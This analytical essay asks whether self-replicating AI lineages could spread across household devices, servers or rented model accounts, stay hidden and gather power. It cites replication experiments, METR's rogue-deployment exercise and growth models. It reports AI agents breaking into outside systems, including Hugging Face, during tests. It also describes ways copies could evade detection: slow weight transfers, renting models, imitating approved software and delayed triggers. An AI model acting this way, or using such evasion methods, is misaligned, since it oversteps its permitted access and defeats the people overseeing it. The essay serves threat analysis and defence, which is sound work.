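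The comparison of harm is lopsided because outages and recovery costs are easier to price than stolen secrets. Code Red and Slammer did most of their damage within days or weeks. Conficker's damage was more spread out, and SolarWinds exposed government networks, a harm that repair costs don't measure. Nobody yet knows how much harm Volt Typhoon's access will do. Fast programs clearly did more harm per day, but that doesn't show which kind does more in total.

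None of these cases shows that takedowns select for patience. Conficker changed when its developers released new versions, and the SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon hackers were patient because their goals required it. They also worked to maintain their access, and the advisory on Volt Typhoon describes the group devoting continuing resources to this. A rogue AI lineage would have to do that work without human help. Worms driven by AI models might manage it, and then Volt Typhoon would be a better guide to their lifespan than Conficker. A lineage that only copied itself blindly would depend, as Conficker does, on finding neglected machines.

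## What current AI systems show about slow, hidden copying

Researchers have begun to measure whether an AI lineage could maintain its own access to machines. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the separate parts of self-copying. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and keep access afterwards. None could do every part, and the institute cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

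Models have since become much better at setting up copies. Their ability to keep access to machines matters more for a hidden population, but the main experiments of 2026 measure how many machines a model reaches and provide little evidence about how long it would stay there.

### Fifteen television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The team wanted to know whether a model could spread across cheap household devices.

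They first tested whether such devices could run a useful model. The team bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so each held one slice and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 500-word page would take nearly half an hour. As 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, the researchers connected and configured the boxes themselves, so the demonstration shows where a model can run but not whether it could get there on its own.

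Another test measured whether a model could get AI software working on unfamiliar hardware, which involves choosing compatible software and working through errors specific to each machine. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a powerful gaming graphics card, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). An ordinary worm runs only on the systems its author planned for, so this ability would give a rogue population a wider range of hosts. A wide host range is one of the traits that make a pest hard to eradicate.

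In the third experiment, the researchers told an AI agent to spread to eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials. Three smaller models, including the Gemma model from the television boxes, didn't set up any of the machines. Because there were only five trials, GLM-5.2's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

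The researchers had also made the break-in easy by giving the imitation devices a maintenance interface that required no password. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound for that reason. GLM-5.2 itself stayed on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the outbreak, so the experiment had a central off switch that a real replicator would lack.

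Critics focused on these simplifications. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the objections that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments don't demonstrate self-replication. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer, whom Nolan quotes, added that the researchers' own testing software launched the agents and that the agents were explicitly told to spread. He is right that nobody has shown the full cycle, and Zhou and Freeman say so too.

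The missing password also occurs in real devices, though: some television boxes ship with that interface open, as 林 reports from an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Criminals have already built a network called Kimwolf out of more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, accordingly calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

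Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which is only weeks away. They extrapolate from the historical trend, in which small models gain 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Even if the trend holds, a small model with the same overall score might be worse at this particular task, and it would still have to break into devices that do require a password.

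### Slow without being patient

According to 爱范儿, the team estimates that a 9-billion-parameter model running on television boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to install one working copy. If every attempt succeeded and the copies did nothing else, their number would double in that time. If half the attempts failed, it would double every 2.0 to 3.6 days, which agrees with Zhou and Freeman, who say the doubling time would be "days".

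At three days per doubling, one copy would have 133,000 descendants after 51 days. The quiet lineage in the invented example would need about 13 months to reach that number. The television-box replicator is much slower than Slammer but much faster than the lineages that takedowns are supposed to favour.

The copies would be slow because of weak hardware rather than patience, and takedowns might even select for faster copies. In the earlier growth model, each lineage does best at a certain level of activity. If weak hardware holds every copy below that level, a slightly faster variant gains more from extra copying than it loses to extra takedowns. Selection would then favour faster copies until the hardware let them exceed the best level, and would favour patience only after that.

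The population would have little computing power for its size. Two million boxes, as many as Kimwolf had, could run about 133,000 copies at 15 boxes each. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that the boxes together would match about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of one data centre.

Splitting each copy across 15 boxes also makes it fragile. Suppose each box has a 1% chance each day of dropping out because somebody resets it or throws it away. The chance that all 15 last the day is $0.99^{15}$, or 86%, so a copy that can't replace a missing box has a 14% chance of failing every day. A population that would otherwise double every three days would take almost nine days. If the daily chance per box were 2%, the population would shrink. According to 爱范儿, software for splitting models can arrange a replacement when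 a device drops out. That would remove most of this weakness, but finding spare boxes requires more scanning and break-ins.

A copy that fitted on one device would avoid the problem. Saxton tried a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights, which has 4 GB of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the 15 boxes, and used at most about 1.3 GB of memory. The computer warmed from 54 to 68 degrees and kept doing its normal work, so someone who hadn't installed the model might well not have noticed it.

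The model was too unreliable to be much of a threat. Saxton told it to control three named devices and refuse all other requests. When he asked for a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist, the model issued the command anyway. He thinks a version four times as large would probably have done better, but it needed 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB to spare. The test took one evening and used only six prompts, but it illustrates the conflict between using few resources and being capable, which better small models are gradually easing.

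### What internet providers could notice

The television-box replicator would leave traces in network traffic. To copy itself, it has to send several gigabytes of weights to devices that don't normally exchange large files, and Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect this. A model split across boxes also produces a steady stream of messages between them. Few homes have 15 television boxes, so most copies would span several homes and send these messages through the providers' networks.

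Slowness helps the defenders here, because a new copy needs a day or more after its weights arrive to install the next one. A provider that checked its traffic every day and cut off suspicious customers could stop many copies before they copied themselves. In terms of the epidemic model, very little transmission would happen before symptoms.

Sending the weights slowly can also hide the transfer. Five gigabytes sent over 28 hours average 0.4 megabits a second, far less than a video stream. Zhou and Freeman also mention that a worm could download the weights again from a public site, so no large file would pass between infected devices. A television box downloading a language model is still unusual, but to notice it, a provider would need to look at the destination of the traffic as well as its volume.

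Customers also have to clean their devices. 爱范儿 cites research on existing malware in which providers moved infected customers to a restricted connection and told them why. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

The second number matters more for patient copies. A loss of 74% in two weeks is about 10% a day, about 75 times the rate at which Conficker declined in the median country. The quiet lineage in the invented example makes 0.04 new copies per copy per day, so on devices like these it would die out even if nobody searched for it. Only lineages that copied fairly fast, or that could survive whatever removed the others, would last. The comparison is rough, because Conficker's rate is a net figure that includes reinfections, while the two-week figure follows particular infections until they end. But it suggests that cheap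 household devices, which get most of the attention as hosts for slow replicators, may be poor hosts for very slow ones.

Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect but also preparing for a world where such replicators are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). 爱范儿 describes the defensive part of the research as borrowing its aim from public health, which is to push the basic reproduction number below 1 so that the worm dies out, without trying to find every copy.

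### Faster copying between servers

The self-copying experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, published in May 2026, used much better hardware. An agent had to break into another machine through a weakness the researchers had planted, then start a working copy of a model there, along with its own software and instructions. The new copy could then repeat the process against the next target.

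Success depended heavily on the model:

| Model in control | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6% to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in about a year. The commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, installed Qwen instead of copying their own weights, so the 81% applies only to the first copy. A descendant that ran on Qwen alone would succeed about as often as Qwen does.

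Qwen3.6-27B did better than the older Qwen3.5-122B with less than a quarter of the parameters, and it needed only one data-centre graphics processor. A copy can evidently become smaller and more capable at the same time.

Higher success rates also make copying harder to notice. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 6% of them needs about 17 attempts per new copy on average. At 33% it needs about three, and at 81% about 1.2. Each failure may set off an alarm, so a more capable lineage could spread at the same speed with much less visible activity, even if it made no effort to hide.

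One copy took about 50 minutes. At that rate, one copy could become more than 130,000 after 17 doublings, or about 14 hours, if targets never ran out. They would run out early, because machines with such processors are far scarcer than television boxes, and their owners pay for them and monitor their use. Critics also objected that moving more than 100 gigabytes of weights is conspicuous. Sending that much in an hour requires an average of more than 220 megabits a second. This might pass as normal on a server that handles large files all day, but it would stand out on most company networks if someone were monitoring them.

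Zhou and Freeman cite other work in which AI agents scanned their own network, broke into more machines and copied model weights across a cluster of graphics processors. Data-centre hardware therefore allows fast copying, but it is expensive and closely watched. Television boxes are cheap and lightly monitored, but copying to them is slow. No defender tried to stop the agents in either the Palisade or the Anthropic experiments.

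### Copying text files and renting the model

The text that defines an OpenClaw agent takes up 50 kilobytes, a two-millionth of 100 gigabytes, so an internet provider that looks for large transfers wouldn't notice it. *Personality self-replicators* points out that some AI companies have begun to guard against theft of model weights. Those safeguards don't help here, because the agent leaves the weights where they are and pays to use them.

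| What the agent copies | Data to move | Time | What each copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model, to television boxes | several gigabytes | 28 to 51 hours to install | about 15 boxes |
| A larger model, to a server | can exceed 100 gigabytes | about 50 minutes per copy | a data-centre processor |
| Text files only | about 50 kilobytes | about a second to upload | a server and a paid model account |

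The times in the table aren't strictly comparable, since the last one leaves out the work of opening accounts and finding money. That work would probably limit how fast an agent can copy itself, because an agent can upload itself in a second but would need longer to earn next month's server bill.

The model provider could also have a record of such an agent's activity, because all of the agent's reasoning runs on the provider's computers. Although the copies would be hard to notice by their traffic, a provider that learned to recognise one by its instructions could cut off every copy in that lineage on the same day. No internet provider could do this to a population spread over television boxes. Switching to an open-weight model would end this dependence, but the agent would then need to find hardware to run it.

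Cheap copying favours speed over patience, at least at first. When the first such agents found a way to pay for themselves, those that copied themselves fastest would take most of the available accounts and customers. Slower, more careful agents would have a better chance once these were taken, as in the crowded version of the growth model.

*Personality self-replicators* suspects that a project called Moltbunker is a cryptocurrency scam that will never work, but considers it plausible that a working project of the same sort could appear within a year.

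### Hiding from people who are looking

The experiments so far measure copying. The most direct evidence on concealment is METR's frontier risk assessment of May 2026, which covers AI agents inside the companies that build them. The podcast host Wiblin calls it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside those companies before outsiders know the models exist. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part. In one exercise, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment (a set of agents running without permission) and not get caught.

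METR judged that small rogue deployments were possible but would probably not survive an active investigation. This supports the view that hidden AI can be contained if somebody investigates. It is weaker evidence about how long a deployment would last if nobody had a reason to investigate.

The result may not apply to copies outside a company, where investigators would have no central records to search. But a few extra AI agents are easier to overlook in a developer's data centre, which legitimately runs vast numbers of them, than on a device that isn't meant to run a language model. A human tester can also find gaps that current models wouldn't find or wouldn't try to use.

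In 2026, OpenAI and Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Claude models were behind four other known break-ins. The Claude models had been given the impression that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's September assessment concluded that the Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly and found no attempt at concealment.

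So these agents were not patient and, as far as Anthropic could tell, were not trying to be stealthy. Their victims still might not have noticed them, because an intruder who makes no effort to hide can go unseen on a badly monitored system. A victim who learns of a break-in from the AI's developer is relying on records that the developer happened to keep. An agent that ran on an open-weight model and rented its own server would leave no such records with any AI company.

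The incidents also don't demonstrate everything a hidden population would need to do. Breaking into a system during a test takes hours or days, and the model's developer pays for the computing. Nobody has publicly shown an AI agent that, like the human hackers of Volt Typhoon, kept its access for months despite routine maintenance and paid its own costs.

### What later copies inherit

One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to the conditions for evolution. The researchers had a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, try to get AI software running on a machine. They then gave a fresh instance of the same model the code, working files and short notes that the previous instance had left. In the first generation, 45% of attempts succeeded. Over six generations, the rate rose to between 61% and 84%.

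The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so all of the improvement came from what earlier copies had written down, including which approaches had failed. This answers part of the objection that exact copies of a weights file can't vary. Two lineages with identical weights could come to behave quite differently if they carried different notes, and their descendants would inherit the difference. (Letting the small model ask a stronger one for help made little difference, because it often didn't know what to ask.)

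The notes accumulated knowledge of how to install software, which makes copying faster and more reliable. The experiment did not reward copies for using fewer resources or staying hidden. The researchers also did not delete lineages caught by a detector or let rival lineages compete. The copies learned from their predecessors' notes, which requires no selection.

None of the evidence from AI systems shows takedowns changing which kinds of copies make up a population. Air and colleagues compared models that people had built and chosen, METR asked whether investigators would find a deployment, and the 2026 incidents involved agents that were still doing the tasks they had been given.

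A direct test would start many lineages, each with different notes, on an isolated network, run a detector that deletes the copies it finds, and check after some generations whether the survivors copy more slowly, hide better, or both. A successful test would also produce a worm that was good at evading that detector, which is a reason to run it only with agents too weak to be a threat outside the laboratory.

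## Whether a population can gain power and stay hidden

A hidden population that never gains power is a nuisance at most. It could become dangerous if its copies slowly gathered computing power, money, access to important systems or influence over people, until they could do something nobody could stop. Gathering any of these takes visible activity, so the danger depends largely on how much a population can gather before someone notices.

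In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine what traces an AI outside human control would leave. They interviewed 14 experts and focused on open-source intelligence, which outsiders can collect without privileged access. They rate 12 kinds of trace by how easy each is to collect and how much it would reveal. There is no confirmed case on which to test these ratings.

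### Computing power

An agent that relies on one of the most capable commercial models has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few companies. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to those companies' servers was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary developers send similar traffic, so an agent stands out only if the volume or timing is unusual, and a slow agent can keep both normal. The model's provider can see much more than an outside observer, although some providers let business customers turn off logging.

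An agent that runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls sends nothing to these companies. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it leaves almost no traces visible from outside. The drawback is that the model is weaker. One engineer they interviewed said that models running on computers that cost under $5,000 are "really not that smart", although small models are improving quickly. The cybersecurity director said that a model near the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors, and that some designs need 72 or more. Whoever paid for those processors would probably notice if someone else was using them.

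A population could instead combine many weak devices, as Zhou and Freeman did when they ran a model on 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives speeds for an ordinary data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100, running a model with 8 billion parameters. With software that handles many requests together, one chip produced 13,392.5 tokens a second. The number of boxes needed to match it is

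$$15 \times \frac{13{,}392.5}{0.39} \approx 515{,}000$$

How fast a chip produces tokens depends heavily on how it is used. The same H100 produced only 24.1 tokens a second with basic software that handled one request at a time. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) measured a different chip, the L20, running a much larger model for 24 hours.

| Chip and workload | Tokens per second | Boxes needed to match it |
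|---|---|---|
| H100, one request at a time | 24.1 | 930 |
| L20, ten requests at once, larger model | 108.84 | 4,200 |
| H100, fixed batches of 32 requests | 653.5 | 25,000 |
| H100, many requests with efficient software | 13,392.5 | 515,000 |

The earlier estimate that two million boxes would match about 40 H100s is 50,000 boxes per chip, which is within this range. The models differ, but that probably doesn't favour the chip. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists the 26-billion-parameter model as Gemma4-26B-A4B, and "A4B" means it uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token. The H100 was running a model that uses all 8 billion of its parameters.

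Matching a busy H100 would therefore take about half a million boxes, which would cost $28 million. Most owners wouldn't notice, since the BadBox 2.0 criminals hid software on millions of similar devices. But the chance that nobody notices falls quickly as the number of devices grows. Suppose each box has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day that a researcher or internet provider examines it and recognises the software. With 930 boxes, the first discovery would take about 108 days on average. With 515,000, there would be about five discoveries a day and only a 0.6% chance of getting through a given day unnoticed. A single discovery gives defenders a sample they can use to search for the rest.

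*Beyond Training* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that many small, scattered deployments could together rival a large one without any of them crossing a detection threshold. This is a weakness of rules based on the size of a site, such as a limit on how many chips one customer can rent. It is much less of a problem for scans that recognise the software itself, because every device the population adds is another chance to detect it.

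Half a million boxes would also be much less useful than the chip, so for most purposes a population would gain more from stealing one cloud account than from breaking into all those boxes. Each group of 15 still writes only 0.39 tokens a second, so adding boxes lets the population do more tasks at once but doesn't speed up any of them. A task that required 50,000 tokens of reasoning in sequence would take a group 36 hours, while the H100 would finish it in 35 minutes even at its slowest speed in the table.

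### Money

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day, for about $75. A thousand such agents would need about $27 million a year. They would have to earn the money, steal it, or steal the computing power, which would show up on the victim's bill.

Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and cloud billing departments are the best placed to notice a population gaining power. Anyone can look up transfers on most cryptocurrency networks, but one of the intelligence specialists interviewed warned that analysts tend to overestimate how much they can learn about a particular agent from these records. An agent's payments are also hard to distinguish from the automated payments that businesses routinely make.

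Patience helps a population gain power while staying hidden, up to a point. An agent that earns $75 a day from small online jobs looks like a freelancer. A thousand agents could look like a thousand freelancers if they used separate accounts, but each account would need an identity that passed the payment company's checks. If the agents pooled their money to buy something large, such as a server cluster, the purchase would link their accounts.

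### Access to systems

Breaking into a network leaves records of log-ins, new connections and requests to parts of the system that people rarely use. Usually only the victim can see these records. The cybersecurity director expected a capable agent to first find out which monitoring tools were present and then use only software the organisation had already approved, so that it looked like a legitimate engineer. A spreading agent might also repair the flaw it had used, to keep other intruders out, and an unexplained repair would then be a clue.

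Automated detection of unusual behaviour has a poor record. A security engineer with experience of such systems told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. This is encouraging if defenders have already caught a relative of the copy they are looking for, but much less so if the whole lineage is new to them.

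### Influence over people

Unlike the other kinds of power, influence always involves witnesses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. Bollinger and colleagues rate user reports as easy to collect and highly revealing.

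The incidents involved ordinary deployed systems, not escaped ones, and the users knew they were dealing with an AI. A contractor who believes a remote client is human has no reason to report it as an AI. If the client pays on time and asks for nothing illegal, the contractor may have nothing to report.

Influence over an institution might leave traces that emerge more slowly, such as contracts shifting to fewer suppliers or spending that departs from the stated strategy. Procurement and budget records are often public, but Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody currently checks them for signs of AI control. They consider this kind of harm more immediate from an AI that the institution itself has deployed, since that AI doesn't need to break in. Such an AI isn't part of a rogue population, but if it began acquiring resources elsewhere, it would start to resemble one and leave more of the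 traces described above.

### Storing power and using it

Some kinds of power are much easier to hide when unused. A stolen password, the key to a cryptocurrency wallet or a copy of a model's weights on a disconnected drive uses no processor time and sends no traffic. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if someone shared a dangerous model's weights with even a limited group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

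Running a large model uses electricity and produces heat. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a server with eight H100s. When it handled one request at a time, the server drew between 1.7 and 3.2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle running continuously. It produced an eleventh of the output it did under heavy use but still drew about two-thirds of the power. Using such a server lightly would therefore be an inefficient way for a patient agent to reduce its electricity trace. It would do better to move to smaller hardware or share a server that was already busy.

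*The Closing Window* says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors. But access stored for later use goes stale. If 5% of a population's stolen passwords stopped working each month, half would be useless after about 14 months, and the population could find out which half only by trying to log in. Volt Typhoon had to keep working to maintain its access for the same reason.

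Whether a population can do harm while staying hidden depends mostly on how much computing power the harmful act requires. Designing a new weapon might take months of heavy computing, which the population would have to hide the whole time. Shutting down a power station with a password obtained two years earlier might take minutes on a cheap laptop. A population with little computing power could therefore still be dangerous if it had the right access, which is the form of power an outside observer is least likely to see.

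### Critical size and the Allee effect

Some abilities appear only when a population is large enough. One television box can't hold the model that 15 boxes can run together. Growth can also depend on reaching a critical size, if copies spread more easily when there are more of them.

Ecologists call this the *Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing a toxic form of silver survived longer in a group than alone. With a weak Allee effect, small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones. With a strong one, a population below a certain size shrinks, and one above it grows.

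Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. They count a "unit" only if it is running and can help to add more units, so an idle file of weights doesn't count. They begin with $N$ units that work separately. In each round, every unit has a chance $q$ of success, a success adds $\kappa$ units on average, and the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members. If a round lasts a time $\tau$,

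$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if $q$ is smaller. Its size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling $N$ doubles both the gains and the losses.

They then let all the units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. A success adds $\kappa$ units *for each existing unit*, as if one discovery had opened a door that they could all use:

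$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

To work out how $p(N)$ depends on size, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by a constant factor. They assume that each extra step also solves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise have failed, and that $N$ units can divide the search efficiently. Together these assumptions give the chance that the shared attempt fails, which falls as the population grows:

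$$1 - p(N) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}(1 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the chance of success that testers measured for a group of $N_{\text{ref}}$ units, and $\beta$ shows how much collaboration helps. The population stops shrinking and starts growing at the size where $p(N)$ equals $\mu/\kappa$:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

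In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success. Growth requires 20%, so the group would shrink, and the laboratory might conclude that the agents are safe. But with $\beta = 0.035$, a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their ability to break into systems changes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

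The exact threshold means little because it is extremely sensitive to $\beta$. Crawley and Tanaka fitted $\beta$ to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the same example, these values give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses only three data points, and the agents in the test didn't have to add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for experiments and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

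Other assumptions could raise the threshold, remove it or add a second one. If coordination makes large groups less efficient, the critical size in the example rises from 463 to about 1,700. If all discoveries must pass through a bottleneck and $\beta$ is below about 0.026, every population shrinks. If crowding makes large groups less capable than smaller ones, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

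The most doubtful assumption for a hidden population is that it loses the same fraction of its copies at every size. The television-box example shows why a larger population might be easier to discover. Collaboration can also expose a population, because its members have to communicate. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a message board they had created inside the company's own systems to share what they had found. Copies scattered across thousands of homes would have to send such messages over the internet. If they avoided contact to stay hidden, they could not collaborate, and 10,000 isolated copies would be no better at breaking into systems than one.

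### Too small to survive, or suddenly large enough

The Allee effect puts very patient lineages at a disadvantage. In the model, $\mu$ is the fraction of units lost per round, so longer gaps between attempts raise $\mu$ by giving background turnover more time to remove units. Suppose turnover removes 1% of copies a day, there are no takedowns, each success adds one unit per existing unit, and the other numbers match Crawley and Tanaka's example.

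| Days between attempts | Copies lost between attempts | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | under 16 |
| 20 | 18% | about 250 |
| 30 | 26% | about 4,300 |

A population of 1,000 would grow if it made an attempt every 20 days but die out if it made one every 30. Slower attempts might reduce takedowns and so offset some of the lost growth, but people would still replace old machines however cautious the population was.

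Small lineages can also die out by bad luck, even without an Allee effect. During the search in the original example, each quiet copy makes 0.04 new copies a day and has a 0.02 chance of being lost each day. A lineage that starts from a single copy grows on average, but it still has a 0.02/0.04, or 50%, chance of dying out. Starting from ten copies reduces this to about one in 1,000. Many hidden lineages may therefore die out before anyone detects them.

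A surviving population can also become more dangerous with little warning because of the same threshold. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, if defenders become slightly less effective and the success rate needed for growth falls from 20% to 18%, the critical size falls by about half, from 463 to 229. A population of 300 that had been shrinking for months would then start to grow, even though its members were no more capable than before. Better concealment would have the same effect because it also reduces losses, and so would a new model that was slightly better at breaking in.

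How fast the population then grows depends on the time between attempts. With the original 20% threshold and each success again adding one unit per existing unit, a population of 1,000 would take about 23 rounds to double. That is about a day if a round takes an hour, but almost two years if it takes a month. Crossing the threshold turns decline into growth at once, but a sudden takeover would also require fast attempts, which are usually easier to notice.

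### Hiding first and acting later

The most worrying strategy for a hidden population is to stay harmless until it can win and then act. Blind selection can't produce this strategy by itself, because selection depends only on how well copies survive and reproduce now. A lineage that plans to seize a power grid in three years has no more descendants today than an equally quiet lineage with no plans. If keeping the tools for the attack slows its growth at all, it has fewer. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, and the tools reduce one lineage's growth rate by 0.001 a day. After two years, there would be 48 copies with the tools for every 100 without them.

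Selection can favour delayed action if acting on the same trigger helped earlier generations leave more descendants. Suppose some copies spread only on public holidays, when fewer security staff are working. Each holiday gives them an advantage, so after enough holidays they could make up most of the population. Desert plants whose seeds sprout only after heavy rain evolved in a similar way. But a trigger for taking over the world could not have spread like this, because no earlier generation took over the world and left more descendants as a result.

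A trigger that evolved for an ordinary purpose could still have serious effects in a new situation. If copies had evolved to speed up whenever takedowns became rare, they would all speed up at about the same time if a war distracted the defenders or a government cancelled the search. This would look like a coordinated attack, even though the copies had acted without planning or exchanging messages. A person could also write the trigger, as Code Red's author did by setting the days on which the worm would spread and stop.

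An agent that can plan doesn't need this history, because it can work out that an early attack would fail and write instructions for its descendants to wait. Getting every copy to obey is harder. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of acting too soon because of an error or a misjudgement. The chance that they all wait is 37% for one month and less than one in 100,000 for a year. An early action would expose the others if defenders could use the captured copy to find them.

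Small models would probably be worse at waiting. The one that Saxton tested broke a rule in the prompt it was answering, and a frugal population would have to rely on similar or somewhat better models to follow an instruction for years. Selection would also keep working against waiting. If a copy's notes changed so that it spent a little of its savings on spreading, and it wasn't caught, its descendants would gradually outnumber those still waiting. Exact copying would prevent this, but it would also prevent the population from adapting to new defences.

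### What escape scenarios assume

Several writers have published fictional scenarios in which an AI escapes. These show what an author has to assume for a hidden AI to become powerful, but they aren't evidence that such events are likely.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed and works with the copy still inside the company that built it. Most of its further improvement happens on the company's computers, which are supposed to be running U3, so it doesn't have to hide a large amount of computing. Bollinger and colleagues begin their hypothetical escape similarly, with an agent that obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption, the agent has already placed copies outside the company.

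In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy pays for computing power with a cryptocurrency scheme, then uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to take over a billion devices. If these were all television boxes like Anthropic's, they would produce about as many tokens as 1,900 busy H100s. The story's devices all have adequate computing power, so their total would be higher. Clippy also trains itself into a much stronger system across them, which requires far more communication between devices than running separate copies does.

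The other two scenarios involve little hiding. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, the developer quickly announces that its AI has escaped, and within days the AI contacts the US president with demands. *AI and Leviathan* describes several weaker AIs that spread as malware and soon become widely known. They help break up the open internet but don't take over, partly because the author assumes shortages of data and computing power slow the development of stronger AI.

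U3 and Clippy both hide because they can plan, not because takedowns have removed less careful variants. U3 releases engineered diseases only about a year after its training, and Clippy wipes out humanity within a month. Both stories depend on an AI that is already exceptionally capable when it escapes and can quickly obtain huge computing resources. A population of slow copies on neglected devices would start with neither advantage and would have to gain both over months or years in which defenders could be looking for it.

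## Whether delay helps defenders or the hidden population

A population that needs more than a year to reach a critical size gives defenders that long to find it. But its copies are harder to notice, and for most of that time there are very few of them. A second model, again with invented numbers, shows when the extra time outweighs the difficulty of detection and when it doesn't.

### The chance of reaching a size unseen

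Suppose a lineage starts from one copy and grows at a constant rate $r$, so it has $e^{rt}$ copies after $t$ days. People notice each copy at a rate of $h$ per day, so they notice the lineage as a whole at a rate of $he^{rt}$. The lineage reaches $N$ copies on day $T$, when $e^{rT} = N$. Adding up the daily rates until then gives the average number of times that people would notice a copy:

$$\int_0^T h e^{rt}\,dt = \frac{h}{r}\left(e^{rT} - 1\right) = \frac{h}{r}(N - 1)$$

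If people notice copies independently of one another, the chance that they notice none is $e$ raised to minus this number:

$$P = e^{-(h/r)(N-1)}$$

A lineage accumulates $(N-1)/r$ copy-days as it grows to $N$. One that grows half as fast accumulates twice as many, which gives people twice as many chances to notice it. Slower growth therefore helps a lineage stay hidden only if $h$ falls by a larger factor than $r$.

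For a target of 10,000 copies:

| Lineage | $r$ | $h$ | Days needed | Chance of arriving unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 46 | 0.007 |
| Ten times slower, ten times quieter | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 460 | 0.007 |
| Ten times slower, a hundred times quieter | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 460 | 0.61 |

These lineages are much stealthier than the ones in the original example. The quiet copies in that example faced a 1% daily chance of takedown, and their lineage still grew, but it would have had only a 1% chance of reaching ten copies without anyone noticing one. The spies that Mandiant investigates face a daily chance of discovery of about 0.6%, several thousand times the rate in the table's last row. Discovery rates on neglected household devices may be closer to that last row, as the size of the BadBox 2.0 network suggests.

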